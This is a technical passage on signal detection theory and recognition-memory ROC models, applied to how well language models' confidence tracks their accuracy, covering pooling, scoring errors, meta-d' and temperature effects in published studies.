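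For any curve that rises from (0, 0) to (1, 1), we can also construct a graded variable that produces it. If new items' strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a criterion at 1 − F has a false-alarm rate of F. We can then distribute the old items' strengths so that the share above 1 − F equals the curve's hit rate at each F.

Graded strengths can even reproduce the dual-process curve from Jang and colleagues' experiment. About 11% of the old words need a strength between .8 and .9, 16% need one between .9 and 1, and the 27% that the students supposedly recollected need one above 1, where there are no new words. If strengths above 1 seem artificial, these words could go in the top hundred-thousandth of the scale instead, and no feasible experiment would detect the difference. A smooth ROC therefore cannot rule out graded evidence in general. It also cannot rule out discrete states in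 general, because some rating habits can bend the straight lines that discrete states would otherwise produce.

An ROC can still rule out particular models. Its slope at each point is the likelihood ratio, or how much more common that level of confidence is among signal cases than among noise cases. Rescaling doesn't change this ratio. On a straight section the ratio is constant, so any variation in confidence there contains no information about which cases are signal. A straight ROC for word pairs is therefore evidence against useful gradations in memory for pairs, provided people's ratings use whatever information they have.

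Some pairs of distributions also can't be transformed into two normal ones. Rouder and colleagues give the example of new items spread evenly from 0 to 1 and old items spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. A transformation that makes the new items normal has to stretch the values just below 1 towards infinity, which leaves no values for the old items above 1. Similarly, a reliably curved z-ROC rules out two normal distributions on any scale.

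Models with very different distributions often produce nearly the same ROC. Wixted and Mickes fitted five kinds of distribution to the ROC from their 20-point scale, including the normal, the lognormal (heavily skewed to the right) and the exponential. All five fitted the 19 points reasonably well, but the estimated ratio of new-item to old-item spread was 0.83 for the normal distributions and 0.18 for the lognormal ones.

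Forced-choice confidence can provide some of the missing information about scale. Choosing the stronger of two items depends only on their order, but confidence in the choice may depend on how far apart they are. Suppose one pair has strengths of 1 and 2, and another has strengths of 3 and 3.5. The first pair should produce the more confident choice because its difference is larger. Exponentiating the strengths changes the differences to 4.7 and 13.0, so the second pair should then produce the more confident choice. Two scales that are equivalent for a yes-or-no ROC can thus lead to different predictions for rated choices. These predictions assume that people subtract one strength from the other. The joint fits of the unequal-variance model make the same assumption.

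### Random answers and pooled data

The curves so far have been free of error, but real ones contain careless answers. These affect the bend in the z-ROC, which is the main visible difference between the dual-process and unequal-variance models. Yonelinas reports that Ratcliff, McKoon and Tindall found in 1994 that some people consistently had U-shaped z-ROCs, some had straight ones and some had ones that bent the opposite way. As noted earlier, random answers on about 5% of trials can be enough to produce the opposite bend.

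The unequal-variance estimates from Jang and colleagues' experiment show how this happens. Suppose that 5% of all answers are random and spread evenly over the six ratings, and that the five criteria would otherwise give false-alarm rates of .01, .05, .20, .50 and .80. At the strictest criterion, a sixth of the random answers pass. This almost doubles the false-alarm rate, from .010 to .018, but leaves the hit rate at .18. The leftmost point of the z-ROC moves to the right, while the points further along hardly move. The straight line, which had a slope of .72, becomes an upside-down U, with slopes between neighbouring points that fall from .85 to .78, .73 and .72.

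The same calculation only partly supports Yonelinas's suggestion that noise hides the U shape in standard tests. Without noise, the slopes for the dual-process estimates are .27, .56, .79 and .90. With 5% random answers, they become .35, .61, .80 and .89, so the curve is still clearly U-shaped. Straightening it would take much more noise, or noise concentrated on particular ratings. Adding noise to the unequal-variance model never produces a U, so noise cannot explain a U under that model. A significant U is therefore stronger evidence against the unequal-variance model than the absence of a U is against the dual-process model. In data from language models, answers mistakenly scored as right or wrong can distort the curve in a similar way.

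Pooling causes a different problem. People rarely rate the same word twice under the same conditions, so researchers have to combine ratings across words, people or both. *Separating Mnemonic Process From Participant and Item Effects* (Pratte, Rouder and Morey, 2010) describes an example in which half the words are easy (d′ = 3) and half are hard (d′ = 1). Old and new words have equal spread within each half, so each half has a symmetrical ROC, but the pooled ROC is lopsided. When fitted to the pooled ROC, the unequal-variance model gives an old-item standard deviation of 1.39 and the dual-process model gives a recollection rate of 24%, although the example contains neither unequal spread nor recollection. The pooled words are an equal mixture of two graded groups, as in DeCarlo's model.

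To test whether pooling explains the usual asymmetry, they had 97 students study 240 words each, reading every word aloud, and then rate 480 words. They fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates separate effects for each student, each word and the delay between study and test, along with the remaining spread. If pooling caused the asymmetry, the old-item standard deviation should have fallen towards 1 in this model. Instead it was 1.36, compared with 1.26 when they pooled all the data.

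Pooling reduced the asymmetry because the differences between words and between students were about as large for new items as for old ones. In the example with easy and hard words, only the old items differed. Adding the same variance to both distributions brings the ratio of their standard deviations closer to 1. For instance, adding .45 to variances of 1.36² and 1 reduces the ratio from 1.36 to 1.26. Pratte and colleagues also considered whether some words are easier for some students than for others. In a worst case, where this happened only for old words, data with equal spread gave an estimated ratio of 1.21, well below 1.36.

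The asymmetry is therefore real in this experiment, but pooling may not be harmless elsewhere. If the words in one condition vary more than those in another, pooling can create a difference in slope between the conditions. It also makes estimates look far too precise. The 95% interval for average sensitivity was .28 wide in the full model but .05 wide after pooling.

### Opposite verdicts from better methods

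Better methods have not settled which model fits best. In *Hierarchical single- and dual-process models of recognition memory*, Pratte and Rouder (2011) reanalysed data from the same 97 students with hierarchical versions of both models. They let recollection vary across students and words in one model, and the spread of old items in the other. They first ran simulations, as Jang and colleagues had done, and their measure of fit correctly identified which model had generated the simulated data.

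With the real data, the dual-process model scored 137 points better on this measure, the deviance information criterion, which combines misfit with a penalty for flexibility. It also scored better in every comparison between corresponding versions of the two models. Pooling over words does not explain the disagreement with Jang and colleagues, because the dual-process model still scored 44 points better when Pratte and Rouder ignored differences between words. The penalties for the two main versions were almost equal, so the result comes from how well the models fit the data.

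The difference per rating is nevertheless small. The misfit scores differ by 132, which corresponds to a log-likelihood difference of 66 across about 46,600 ratings. On average, the dual-process model made each rating only about 0.14% more probable than its rival did. An advantage this small can be statistically decisive in a large dataset, but both models assume normal distributions, and a slight error in that assumption could reverse the result.

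Pratte and Rouder do not regard their evidence as overwhelming. Words that were less familiar before the experiment tended to have higher recollection rates, as did students with lower baseline familiarity. This suggests that recollection and familiarity may not be separate processes. However, the model fitted considerably worse when Pratte and Rouder made recollection depend entirely on baseline familiarity. They would find either model more convincing if an experiment could change one of its parameters without changing the others.

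### Are these only two descriptions of the same data?

In *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures* (2021), the psychologist Donald Laming takes the similarity of the fits to mean that the models do not really conflict. He calls strength, recollection and familiarity "no more than different ways of talking about recognition". Five points on a curve cannot identify the process that produced them, so the choice between the models is partly arbitrary. Laming grants that this would change if one could observe, independently of the rating, whether a person had recognised a picture.

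In Laming's experiment, 33 participants looked at 1,000 pictures and took ten recognition tests over the next four months. As memory faded, the ROCs became more symmetrical. In the unequal-variance model, the standard deviation of old pictures exceeded 1 by about .275 for each unit of mean strength. One could describe this change as variability that shrinks along with strength, or as recollection that fades over time. Laming prefers to estimate the share of old pictures retrieved by taking the largest difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Applied to the unequal-variance curve from Jang and colleagues' experiment, this method gives .37, compared with .27 and .58 from the other models.

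Laming is right about a single ROC of the usual kind, but the models differ in more than wording because they make different predictions outside the range where their curves coincide. At a false-alarm rate of .001, one predicts a hit rate of .27 and the other .07. For word pairs, only the dual-process model predicts a straighter curve.

Researchers can also add a second kind of measurement. Wixted and Mickes compared ROCs with the spread of ratings, and Jang and colleagues used the forced-choice test. Each method needs extra assumptions about how people turn memories into responses, and the results so far do not all favour the same model, so the question is difficult but still empirical.

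Laming's explanation of the curve also makes a claim about process, that people judge each picture relative to the one before. In his account, recognising a picture raises the rating above the previous one, so a recognised picture does not always get the top rating, and all-or-none recognition produces a curved ROC. If so, recognised pictures should get lower ratings after a low rating than after a high one. A language model that answers each question in a separate conversation has no previous rating to compare with, so a curved ROC from such a test would need a different explanation. Researchers can also record the network's internal activations separately from its stated confidence, which may provide the kind of independent observation that Laming thought would help.

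## Whether memory models apply to a language model judging its own answers

Memory researchers developed their models for type-1 curves, in which the noise cases are unstudied words. Most studies of language models have no such items. They compare a model's right answers with its wrong ones, which gives a type-2 ROC. Researchers can still fit the recognition equations to these data, because the equations require only two columns of ratings, but answering changes the curve's expected shape.

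### How choosing an answer shapes the curve

Galvin, Podd, Drga and Whitmore analysed this problem in 2003 for tasks with two possible answers, and Maniscalco and Lau built on their work. Suppose the answers are A and B, each right equally often. The evidence x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is −d′/2 when A is right and +d′/2 when B is right. The respondent answers B if x is above 0 and A if it is below. Confidence is the distance of x from 0.

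When B is right, the respondent answers correctly if x is above 0, which has probability Φ(d′/2). A correct answer has confidence above c if x is above c, which has probability Φ(d′/2 − c). A wrong answer has confidence above c if x is below −c, which has probability Φ(−d′/2 − c). Questions to which A is the answer give the same values by symmetry. Dividing by the total shares of right and wrong answers gives

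type-2 hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c) / Φ(d′/2)

type-2 false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c) / Φ(−d′/2).

With d′ = 2, three criteria give these points.

| Criterion c | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | z(false alarm) | z(hit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | .42 | .82 | −0.20 | 0.92 |
| 1 | .14 | .59 | −1.07 | 0.24 |
| 2 | .01 | .19 | −2.39 | −0.88 |

Maniscalco and Lau give the middle point in their chapter. The other two points, and the slopes and fits below, are calculated from the formulas, not measured. A line through the three points has a slope of 0.83, close to the usual human value of 0.8, even though the example has no threshold and the evidence varies equally for both kinds of question.

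The slope is below 1 because wrong answers come only from the tail of a distribution, the part that falls on the wrong side of 0. Their confidence bunches near zero, with a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.45. Right answers come from the main body of the distribution, with a mean of 1.29 and a standard deviation of 0.79. (The ratio of these standard deviations is 0.56, not 0.83, because the slope compares spreads on a rescaled axis.)

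Anyone who fitted recognition models to these points would draw the wrong conclusion. The unequal-variance model would give the "signal" a standard deviation of about 1.2. The dual-process model with R = .30 and d′ = .86 matches the two more lenient points to within .002, which would suggest that the respondent recollected 30% of its right answers. The error is visible only at the strictest point, where those values predict a hit rate of .34 but the true rate is .19.

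A straight z-ROC does not rule out non-normal distributions. Neither distribution of confidence here is normal, but a line accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance in z(hit). Cacioli reports similarly good linear fits for four language models and takes them as support for normal distributions, but this support is weak because truncated distributions can produce equally good fits. Fleming and Lau (2014) also caution in *How to measure metacognition* that type-2 distributions are unlikely to be normal.

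The small bend that remains is in the opposite direction to the dual-process U, with a z-ROC slope of 0.85 between the two stricter points and 0.79 between the two more lenient ones. The choice between two answers therefore would not be enough to explain a clear U in a language model's type-2 curve.

The choice also makes the curve depend on how much the respondent knows. The next table uses the same three criteria for respondents whose confidence makes full use of the evidence.

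| d′ | Answers right | AUROC | z-ROC slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | .66 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 84% | .80 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 93% | .90 | 0.76 |

Two language models could therefore differ in both AUROC and slope just because one finds the questions easier. The slope of 0.905 that Cacioli found for the instruction-trained Llama is within this range. Under these assumptions, a two-way choice can't produce a slope above 1, so it can't explain the base version's slope of 1.182.

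Cacioli's questions, however, were open-ended, which makes them even less like a recognition test or the case the formulas describe. The model selects its answer from many candidates, and how much this selection distorts the curve depends on how many of them were plausible. Wrong answers can also be well learned. In a recognition test, an unstudied word was never on the list, but if many web pages attribute a quotation to the wrong person, a language model may retrieve that error as fully as it retrieves a fact. A high-threshold model rules this out, but Luce's low-threshold model would allow it.

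All-or-none retrieval still has a recognisable effect on a type-2 curve. Suppose a respondent retrieves the answer to 60% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, with confidence unrelated to whether the guess is right. Half the guesses are right, so 80% of all answers are right, and retrieval accounts for .60 / .80 = 75% of the right answers. If retrieved answers always get top confidence, the ROC is a straight line from (0, .75) to (1, 1). With open-ended questions and a 5% chance of a lucky guess, the line starts at a height of .60 / .62 = .97. As in a recognition test, the straight line indicates all-or-none retrieval, but here its starting height is the share of right answers that were retrieved, not the share of facts the respondent knows.

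### When confidence comes from a separate judgement

In the models so far, one quantity determines both the answer and the confidence. *Signal Detection Theory*, an appendix to Mazor's thesis, describes an alternative in which the respondent answers first and then bases confidence on a second variable, which tends to be higher after right answers. If this variable is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, the type-2 z-ROC is a straight line with a slope of 1, and the ordinary d′ formula applies.

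Language models may offer examples of both cases. Using an answer's probability as the measure of confidence is close to the single-quantity case, because the same probabilities select the answer. P(True) and a probe assess an answer that already exists, so they are closer to the second-variable case, although they may draw on much of the same evidence. A slope of 0.83 would be better evidence of unequal spread if it came from a truly separate judgement than if it came from answer probabilities, where selection alone could produce it.

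For yes-or-no questions, confidence has to measure distance from the point where the answer changes, so a 5% probability of "yes" is strong confidence in "no". A researcher who instead used the probability of "yes" as confidence for every answer would score that "no" as a low-confidence answer. According to Maniscalco and Lau, Galvin and colleagues showed that using the raw evidence as confidence in this way typically pushes parts of the type-2 ROC below the diagonal.

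Measuring confidence by distance from that point may still not work if the respondent uses different standards for its two answers. With d′ = 2 and high confidence beginning at a distance of 1 on both sides, the type-2 false-alarm rate is .14 and the hit rate is .59. If high confidence begins at 1.5 for one answer and 0.76 for the other, the pooled false-alarm rate stays the same but the hit rate drops to .54, even though the respondent's evidence has not changed. A language model that expresses high confidence more readily for "yes" than for "no" would seem to know less about its own accuracy for the same reason.

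### Meta-d′ and its limits

*A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) proposed a measure, meta-d′, that removes the effects of response bias and task difficulty. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal respondent with the same relative bias towards one answer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Researchers estimate it by fitting the two-choice theory to the ratings alone, separately for right and wrong answers of each kind. They then divide meta-d′ by the d′ calculated from the answers themselves. The resulting M-ratio is 1 if confidence uses all the evidence behind the answer and less than 1 if some is lost.

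In a simulation of ten million trials, Maniscalco and Lau set d′ to 2 and added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the evidence after each answer, so the noise degraded only the confidence ratings. Meta-d′ was 1.07, giving an M-ratio of about .54.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. M-ratios ranged from about .65 to .90, so the ratings were informative but did not reflect all the available evidence.

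The AUROC and the M-ratio sometimes led to different conclusions. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the AUROC differed between tasks in line with d′, while the M-ratio did not differ significantly. Across all tasks and language models, the correlation between the AUROC and d′ was .9. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio on positive and negative sentences than Mistral had on speech and writing. DeepSeek's task was easier, and easy tasks raise the AUROC even when confidence ratings reflect the evidence less well.

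Meta-d′ corrects for this, but it cannot show what process produced the ratings. Maniscalco and Lau call it "descriptive but not explanatory", because many mechanisms could lower it by the same amount. Servajean and Servajean also cite recent work disputing that the M-ratio is independent of d′ and overall confidence.

The same theory raises a problem for type-1 curves built from an answer followed by a confidence rating. To count as a hit at a strict criterion, a studied word must get the answer "old" and then high confidence. The strict hit rate is therefore the ordinary hit rate multiplied by the type-2 hit rate for "old" answers. Maniscalco and Lau simulated a respondent with d′ = 2 and equal spread whose confidence was noisy after one answer but not after the other, and the z-ROC slope was 0.75. So a slope below 1 can also arise if people are better at judging whether their "old" answers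 are correct than whether their "new" ones are.

If confidence carries no information about accuracy, the curve becomes two straight lines that meet at the point given by the answers alone. Luce's low-threshold model produces the same shape, so a corner in the ROC could come from discrete memory or from uninformative confidence ratings.

Cacioli used meta-d′ for open-ended trivia questions in an earlier version of the study but rejected this use in the July 2026 version. Meta-d′ requires a choice between two answers, which is used to calculate d′, and a separate confidence rating. An open-ended question provides only an answer that is right or wrong and one confidence value. Applying the method anyway means treating "right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli and the confidence bins as the responses. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness by confidence, so their ratio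 is close to 1 whatever the language model does. The small differences that remained in Cacioli's data had a rank correlation of .95 with the z-ROC slopes, so they reflected the shape of the curve rather than how well the language model used its evidence.

Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from information theory:

normalised information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness).

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. In the example of 200 rated answers that introduced the ROC, half the answers were right, so H is 1 bit. The five ratings remove about 0.25 bits, which gives a value of .25. The measure works for any kind of question and assumes no particular distribution. But like the AUROC, it cannot distinguish an all-or-none process from a graded one. It still depends on how hard the questions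 were.

### Designs that supply noise items

A recognition model applies more directly if the researcher sets both classes before the language model responds. Several designs do this, and they suit different recognition models.

| Signal | Noise | Memory models that fit the design |
|---|---|---|
| Facts shown in the prompt | Recombined facts | All the standard recognition models |
| Words supplied by the user | Words the language model produced | Models of source memory |
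| Real names | Invented names | Unequal-variance and mixture models, with care |
| Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Models in which noise items can be detected too |

The closest match to a recognition experiment is to test a model on a list of facts in its prompt. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) had language models read statements that placed a person in a location, then asked about each statement and an equal number of recombined ones, in random order. Their evidence variable was the log-odds of the two replies, log[P(old) / P(new)], with a criterion at zero. This number gives both the answer and its strength, so the ROC does not depend on a separate confidence rating.

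In one experiment, Cao and colleagues varied how many facts shared an element, from 1 to 20. As more facts shared an element, hit rates stayed near their ceiling, but false alarms to recombined facts rose. The log-odds for the recombined facts moved towards zero and then past it, and became more spread out. Cao and colleagues attribute this to something like familiarity with the recombined facts, not to loss of the studied ones. Under the unequal-variance model, more spread among noise items raises the z-ROC slope, so the language model's slope would become less like a person's as the facts overlapped more. Near-perfect hit rates make the slope hard to estimate at a criterion of zero, but researchers can raise the criterion on the log-odds until some studied facts fall below it.

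Recombined facts resemble the rearranged word pairs for which Yonelinas found nearly straight ROCs. Every person and location in the test is familiar, so the dual-process model predicts a nearly straight curve if familiarity applies only to single elements. However, the results would concern memory for the prompt, and the network may use other mechanisms to retrieve what it learned in training. The prompt is also still available to the network when it answers, as if a person could look back at the study list.

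*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested source memory in six language models. In each word pair, either the user supplied the second word or the model made it up. The models later judged where each word came from and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. When tested immediately, they identified their own words perfectly, because those words were still part of the same exchange. When tested after a whole block of pairs, without feedback, they correctly identified 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own.

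Much of this gap reflects a bias toward answering "the user". Treating the user's words as signal gives a hit rate of .76 and a false-alarm rate of .62, for a d′ of 0.42. Feedback brought accuracy to about 57% for both kinds of word, but d′ fell to 0.33, so feedback mainly made the criterion for saying "the user" stricter. These values are averages across quite different language models, one of which reversed its answers under feedback, so they are only a rough guide.

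The design can test whether source ROCs are straight, which was the best evidence for a threshold in people. But in the delayed test, accuracy did not significantly predict confidence once Ranjan and colleagues accounted for other factors. Ratings like these could produce two nearly straight lines even without a threshold in memory, for the reason described above.

Real and invented names would test knowledge from training instead of memory for the prompt. A researcher could ask whether a language model knows of each of 1,000 novelists, half of them invented, and use the log-odds of "yes" as evidence. An invented novelist cannot have been in the training data as a novelist, so these are proper noise items. The signal items are less well controlled, because some real novelists may have appeared too rarely to leave any trace. If 30% of the real names had no trace, the signal cases would be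 a mixture of learned and unlearned names even if memory for the learned ones were fully graded. DeCarlo's model would fit because of the researcher's choice of names, and not because learning itself sometimes fails. The test would also measure recognition of a name, which a language model could manage without knowing a single book by its owner. (Some networks have internal features that respond to known names, which may allow a more direct test.)

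Unanswerable questions are closer to the judgement that matters to users, which is whether the language model can answer at all. The noise items might be questions about the date of a treaty that nobody signed, or about a stranger's childhood nickname. A language model that knows enough history can reject the treaty question because its premise is false, which is like detecting that a new word is new in a memory test. The two-high-threshold model and the working-memory version of the dual-process model both have a parameter for this kind of detection, and in the latter it can push the z-ROC slope above 1. No stored fact contradicts the nickname question, so the language model must rely on finding nothing or on a general rule that such facts are private. Pooling the two kinds of question would mix noise items that the language model can positively reject with items it merely fails to recognise,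 and the slope would then depend partly on how many of each the researcher included.

Researchers can use risk warnings to draw a type-1 curve without confidence ratings, as they do with payoffs and base rates in people. In a second set of experiments, Servajean and Servajean told the language models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5's criterion moved in the expected direction in all three tasks, from below −0.6 when one answer was risky to above 0.6 when the other was. Its d′ also changed by 18% to 41% in three comparisons. The warning may have changed how GPT-5 processed the sentences, in which case the points do not belong to one curve. But d′ also changes along a single curve when the two distributions have unequal spread, and three points per task are too few to distinguish these explanations.

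## What has been measured in language models

Nearly all the published z-ROC slopes for language models come from two papers by Cacioli, which analyse largely the same answers but reach different conclusions about the slopes. For *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (March 2026), Cacioli put 8,000 factual questions to three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B-Instruct and the instruction-trained and base versions of Llama-3-8B. TriviaQA supplied 5,000 of the questions, and Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, supplied the other 3,000. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures (temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen), which gave 168,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability per token.

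The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of language model, question set and temperature, ranging from 0.52 to 0.87. Cacioli argues, much as Wixted does for people, that confidence in right answers varies widely because training has fixed some facts firmly in the network and left others barely known, while wrong answers are best guesses with middling confidence.

In the July 2026 version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know*, Cacioli reused these answers, added Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and got different slopes. The table shows the results at a temperature of 1. The March paper has two columns because Cacioli estimated the ratio of noise spread to signal spread in two ways, by drawing a line through the z-ROC points and by fitting the unequal-variance model to the counts of answers. If both distributions are normal, the two estimates should agree.

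| Language model and questions | March, slope | March, fitted ratio | July, slope with old scoring | July, slope with corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Mistral Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3 base, TriviaQA | 0.78 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Gemma-2 Instruct, TriviaQA | – | – | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3 Instruct, Natural Questions | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
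| Mistral Instruct, Natural Questions | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3 base, Natural Questions | 0.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Gemma-2 Instruct, Natural Questions | – | – | 1.18 | 1.18 |

### How the bins changed the slopes

Between the two papers, Cacioli changed both the bins that group the log-probabilities and the scoring of the answers. The column with the old scoring lets us separate these effects, provided that the old scorer labelled the answers the same way both times. Cacioli does not make this comparison, so the following is inferred from the published figures. On TriviaQA, the new bins raised the three slopes by 0.23, 0.24 and 0.40, while the new scoring changed none of them by more than 0.05. The results on Natural Questions are similar except for Mistral, whose slope rose by 0.10 with the new bins and by another 0.23 with the new scoring.

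The March paper used 20 bins of equal width, and the July version uses eight bins with equal numbers of answers. If most log-probabilities lie near the top of their range and a few lie far below, many of the equal-width cut-offs fall among those few. An ordinary regression line gives the resulting points as much weight as the others, although hardly any answers separate them, while a fit to the counts gives them very little. This would explain why the base version's fitted ratio in March, 1.17, contradicts the slope of 0.78 from the same data but almost matches the July slope of 1.18. In five of the six rows that allow the comparison, the March fitted ratio is closer than the March slope to the July slope calculated with the old scoring. The exception is Mistral on TriviaQA, and Cacioli had warned in March that Mistral's estimates depended heavily on the bins.

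The finding that all three language models have slopes below 1 therefore no longer holds for the base version. The two instruction-trained models still have slopes below 1 in July, but much closer to 1. It is unclear whether Llama-3 Instruct's slope of 0.91 differs reliably from 1, because the confidence intervals that Cacioli describes as excluding 1 are for the slopes calculated before the new scoring. The four slopes are in the same order for both question sets, which is some evidence that the differences between the language models are real.

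The bins may also have lowered the area under the curve (AUROC). Mistral's AUROC on TriviaQA was .713 in March and .855 in July with the old scoring. Wide bins could cause this difference, because right and wrong answers in the same bin count as ties even if the right ones have higher log-probabilities. But Cacioli reported in March that the AUROC hardly changed with equal-count bins, which is hard to reconcile with so large a difference.

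### Right answers scored as wrong

The old scorer accepted an answer only if it matched one of the listed answers exactly or almost letter for letter. It would accept "Paris" but reject "The capital of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine". In March, a hand check of 1,200 answers had already shown that the scorer missed 30.1% of right answers. The problem affected some language models more than others because some are much wordier, although Cacioli had assumed that it affected all conditions about equally. According to the July version, the scorer missed 53% of one language model's right answers and 26% of another's.

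The corrected scorer also accepts any answer that contains a listed answer, and this change raised its agreement with human judges from .76 to .86. Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its AUROC fell from .855 to .792. Before the correction, the least accurate language model seemed to have the most informative confidence, and the most accurate model seemed to have the least informative. Cacioli has withdrawn that claim.

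Mistral's AUROC probably fell because the old scorer and the confidence measure both depended on answer length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes earlier work on this problem, in which a confidence measure scored better by detecting the grader's mistakes. If Mistral's long answers had lower average log-probabilities than its short ones, a scorer that rejected the long ones would make log-probability look better at finding errors than it was. Questions whose answer is a number or an option letter mostly avoid this. The problem is not limited to Cacioli's scorer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes in its review of grading methods that exact matching misses many correct answers from language models.

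Scoring errors remain after the correction. When people checked another 630 answers from seven language models, they found that 18.4% of those the new scorer rejected were right, with a rate that differed by a factor of 2.4 between language models. This matters for the shape of the curve as well as its height. If a share m of the answers scored as wrong are really right, and these are a random sample of the right answers, then

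observed false-alarm rate = (1 − m) × false-alarm rate + m × hit rate,

while the hit rate stays the same. The next table shows what happens to the z-ROC when m is .10, a little over half the average that Cacioli found. The first example has equal spread and a d′ of 1.7. The second follows the dual-process model, with R = .40 and d′ = 1. The entries are slopes between neighbouring points, calculated from the equations.

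| True false-alarm rates | Equal spread, perfect scoring | Equal spread, 10% mislabelled | Dual-process, perfect scoring | Dual-process, 10% mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .01 to .05 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| .05 to .20 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| .20 to .50 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| .50 to .80 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

In the equal-spread example, a line through the mislabelled points has a slope of 1.16, and the AUROC is .85, almost the same as for Llama-3 base on TriviaQA. So Llama-3's slope above 1 might come from the scoring rather than the network. It might also be genuine, because the scorer's misses are unlikely to be random and could be less frequent than average for this model.

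In the dual-process example, the same errors hide a threshold. The z-ROC is clearly U-shaped with perfect scoring, but almost straight, with a slope of 0.87, when some answers are mislabelled. Some answers that the model retrieved with high confidence now count as wrong, so they raise the false-alarm rate even at a strict criterion. As the false-alarm rate approaches zero, the hit rate then falls towards zero instead of levelling off at .40.

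The opposite mistake, scoring a wrong answer as right, can produce a curve that looks like evidence of a threshold. A scorer that tolerates small differences in spelling might accept "Henry VII" where the answer is "Henry VIII". If a language model tends to be confident when it makes such near misses, its most confident errors are left out of the noise cases, and the hit rate stays high as the false-alarm rate approaches zero. Cacioli puts false matches at only about 1.4%, but few would be enough. Among 2,500 wrong answers, 1.4% is 35, and only 25 wrong answers lie above the criterion at a false-alarm rate of .01. If false matches were instead spread evenly over all levels of confidence, they would add a group of supposedly right answers with no more evidence behind them than errors have, which would look like retrieval that sometimes fails completely.

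### Straight lines and untried models

Cacioli's z-ROCs are nearly straight, with R² values of .98 or more, but this is weak support for normal distributions. Lines through both mislabelled curves above have an R² above .99, even though one of those curves has an all-or-none component. The slope also changed from 0.78 to 1.18 when the bins changed. A truly straight z-ROC has the same slope wherever the cut-offs fall, so either the curve bends or nearly empty bins distorted one of the lines. Cacioli acknowledged in March that the gap between slopes and fitted ratios points to some departure from normality, particularly in the instruction-trained models.

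Eight bins also leave out the part of the curve where the dual-process and unequal-variance models differ most, which is below a false-alarm rate of 1%. They give seven points, and the strictest criterion accepts the top eighth of all answers. Judging by Cacioli's fitted lines, this corresponds to a false-alarm rate of between 1% and 3%. The base version gave about 2,600 wrong answers to the TriviaQA questions, so a criterion with a 1% false-alarm rate would accept about 26 of them, and one with a 0.1% rate only two or three. The existing answers could therefore extend the curve a little, but they are too few to show whether the hit rate levels off.

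Nobody appears to have published a fit of the dual-process or mixture model to confidence data from a language model. Of the memory models, Cacioli reports fitting only the unequal-variance model. The data and code are public, so others could fit the rest, but they would first have to deal with the remaining scoring errors and then with the pooling of questions from different subjects. Normalised information, Cacioli's measure of how informative confidence is, was lowest for science and technology questions in all four language models. For Gemma-2 it was .08 in science and .28 in popular culture. Combining subjects that differ this much could make a curve look like a mixture, as pooling easy and hard words does.

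The March study also included a test like the one Jang and colleagues used to compare models of human memory. Each language model chose among four possible answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. But the two instruction-trained ones chose correctly 97.5% and 94.5% of the time, which leaves little room for differences between the models to appear. Llama-3 base, at 80.4%, would be a better candidate for a joint fit. Even with that model, picking an answer from a list is a different task from judging an answer already given, so the link between the two tasks' parameters would need its own justification.

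### Temperature changes the answers

Cacioli designed the March study mainly to test whether temperature moves the criterion. At each step, a language model gives every possible token a score ℓ, and the temperature T determines how scores become probabilities:

p(i) = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T).

If the only two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of .73 at temperature 1, .62 at temperature 2 and almost 1 at temperature 0.1. Temperature does not change the score the network gives a token in a given context. Cacioli therefore predicted, in a preregistration, that temperature would move only the criterion, as payoffs do in human experiments. The AUROC should have stayed constant to within about .016.

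AUROC rose by between .07 and .15 from the lowest temperature to the highest for every language model on both question sets. Accuracy fell at the same time. Llama-3 base answered 59.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly at a temperature of 0.1 and 33.6% at 2, while its AUROC rose from .751 to .857. The comparison with payoffs fails because temperature changes the answers that the language model's confidence is about, whereas a person judges the same words whatever the payoffs are.

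Cacioli attributes the rise to a wider spread of log-probabilities at high temperatures. More specifically, high temperatures may add errors that are easy to detect. These errors occur when sampling happens to pick an improbable token, so the wrong answer also has a low log-probability. Based on the figures for Llama-3 base, answers that became wrong as the temperature rose would make up nearly 40% of its wrong answers at a temperature of 2. The model would then seem better at judging its own accuracy only because the added errors were easier to detect.

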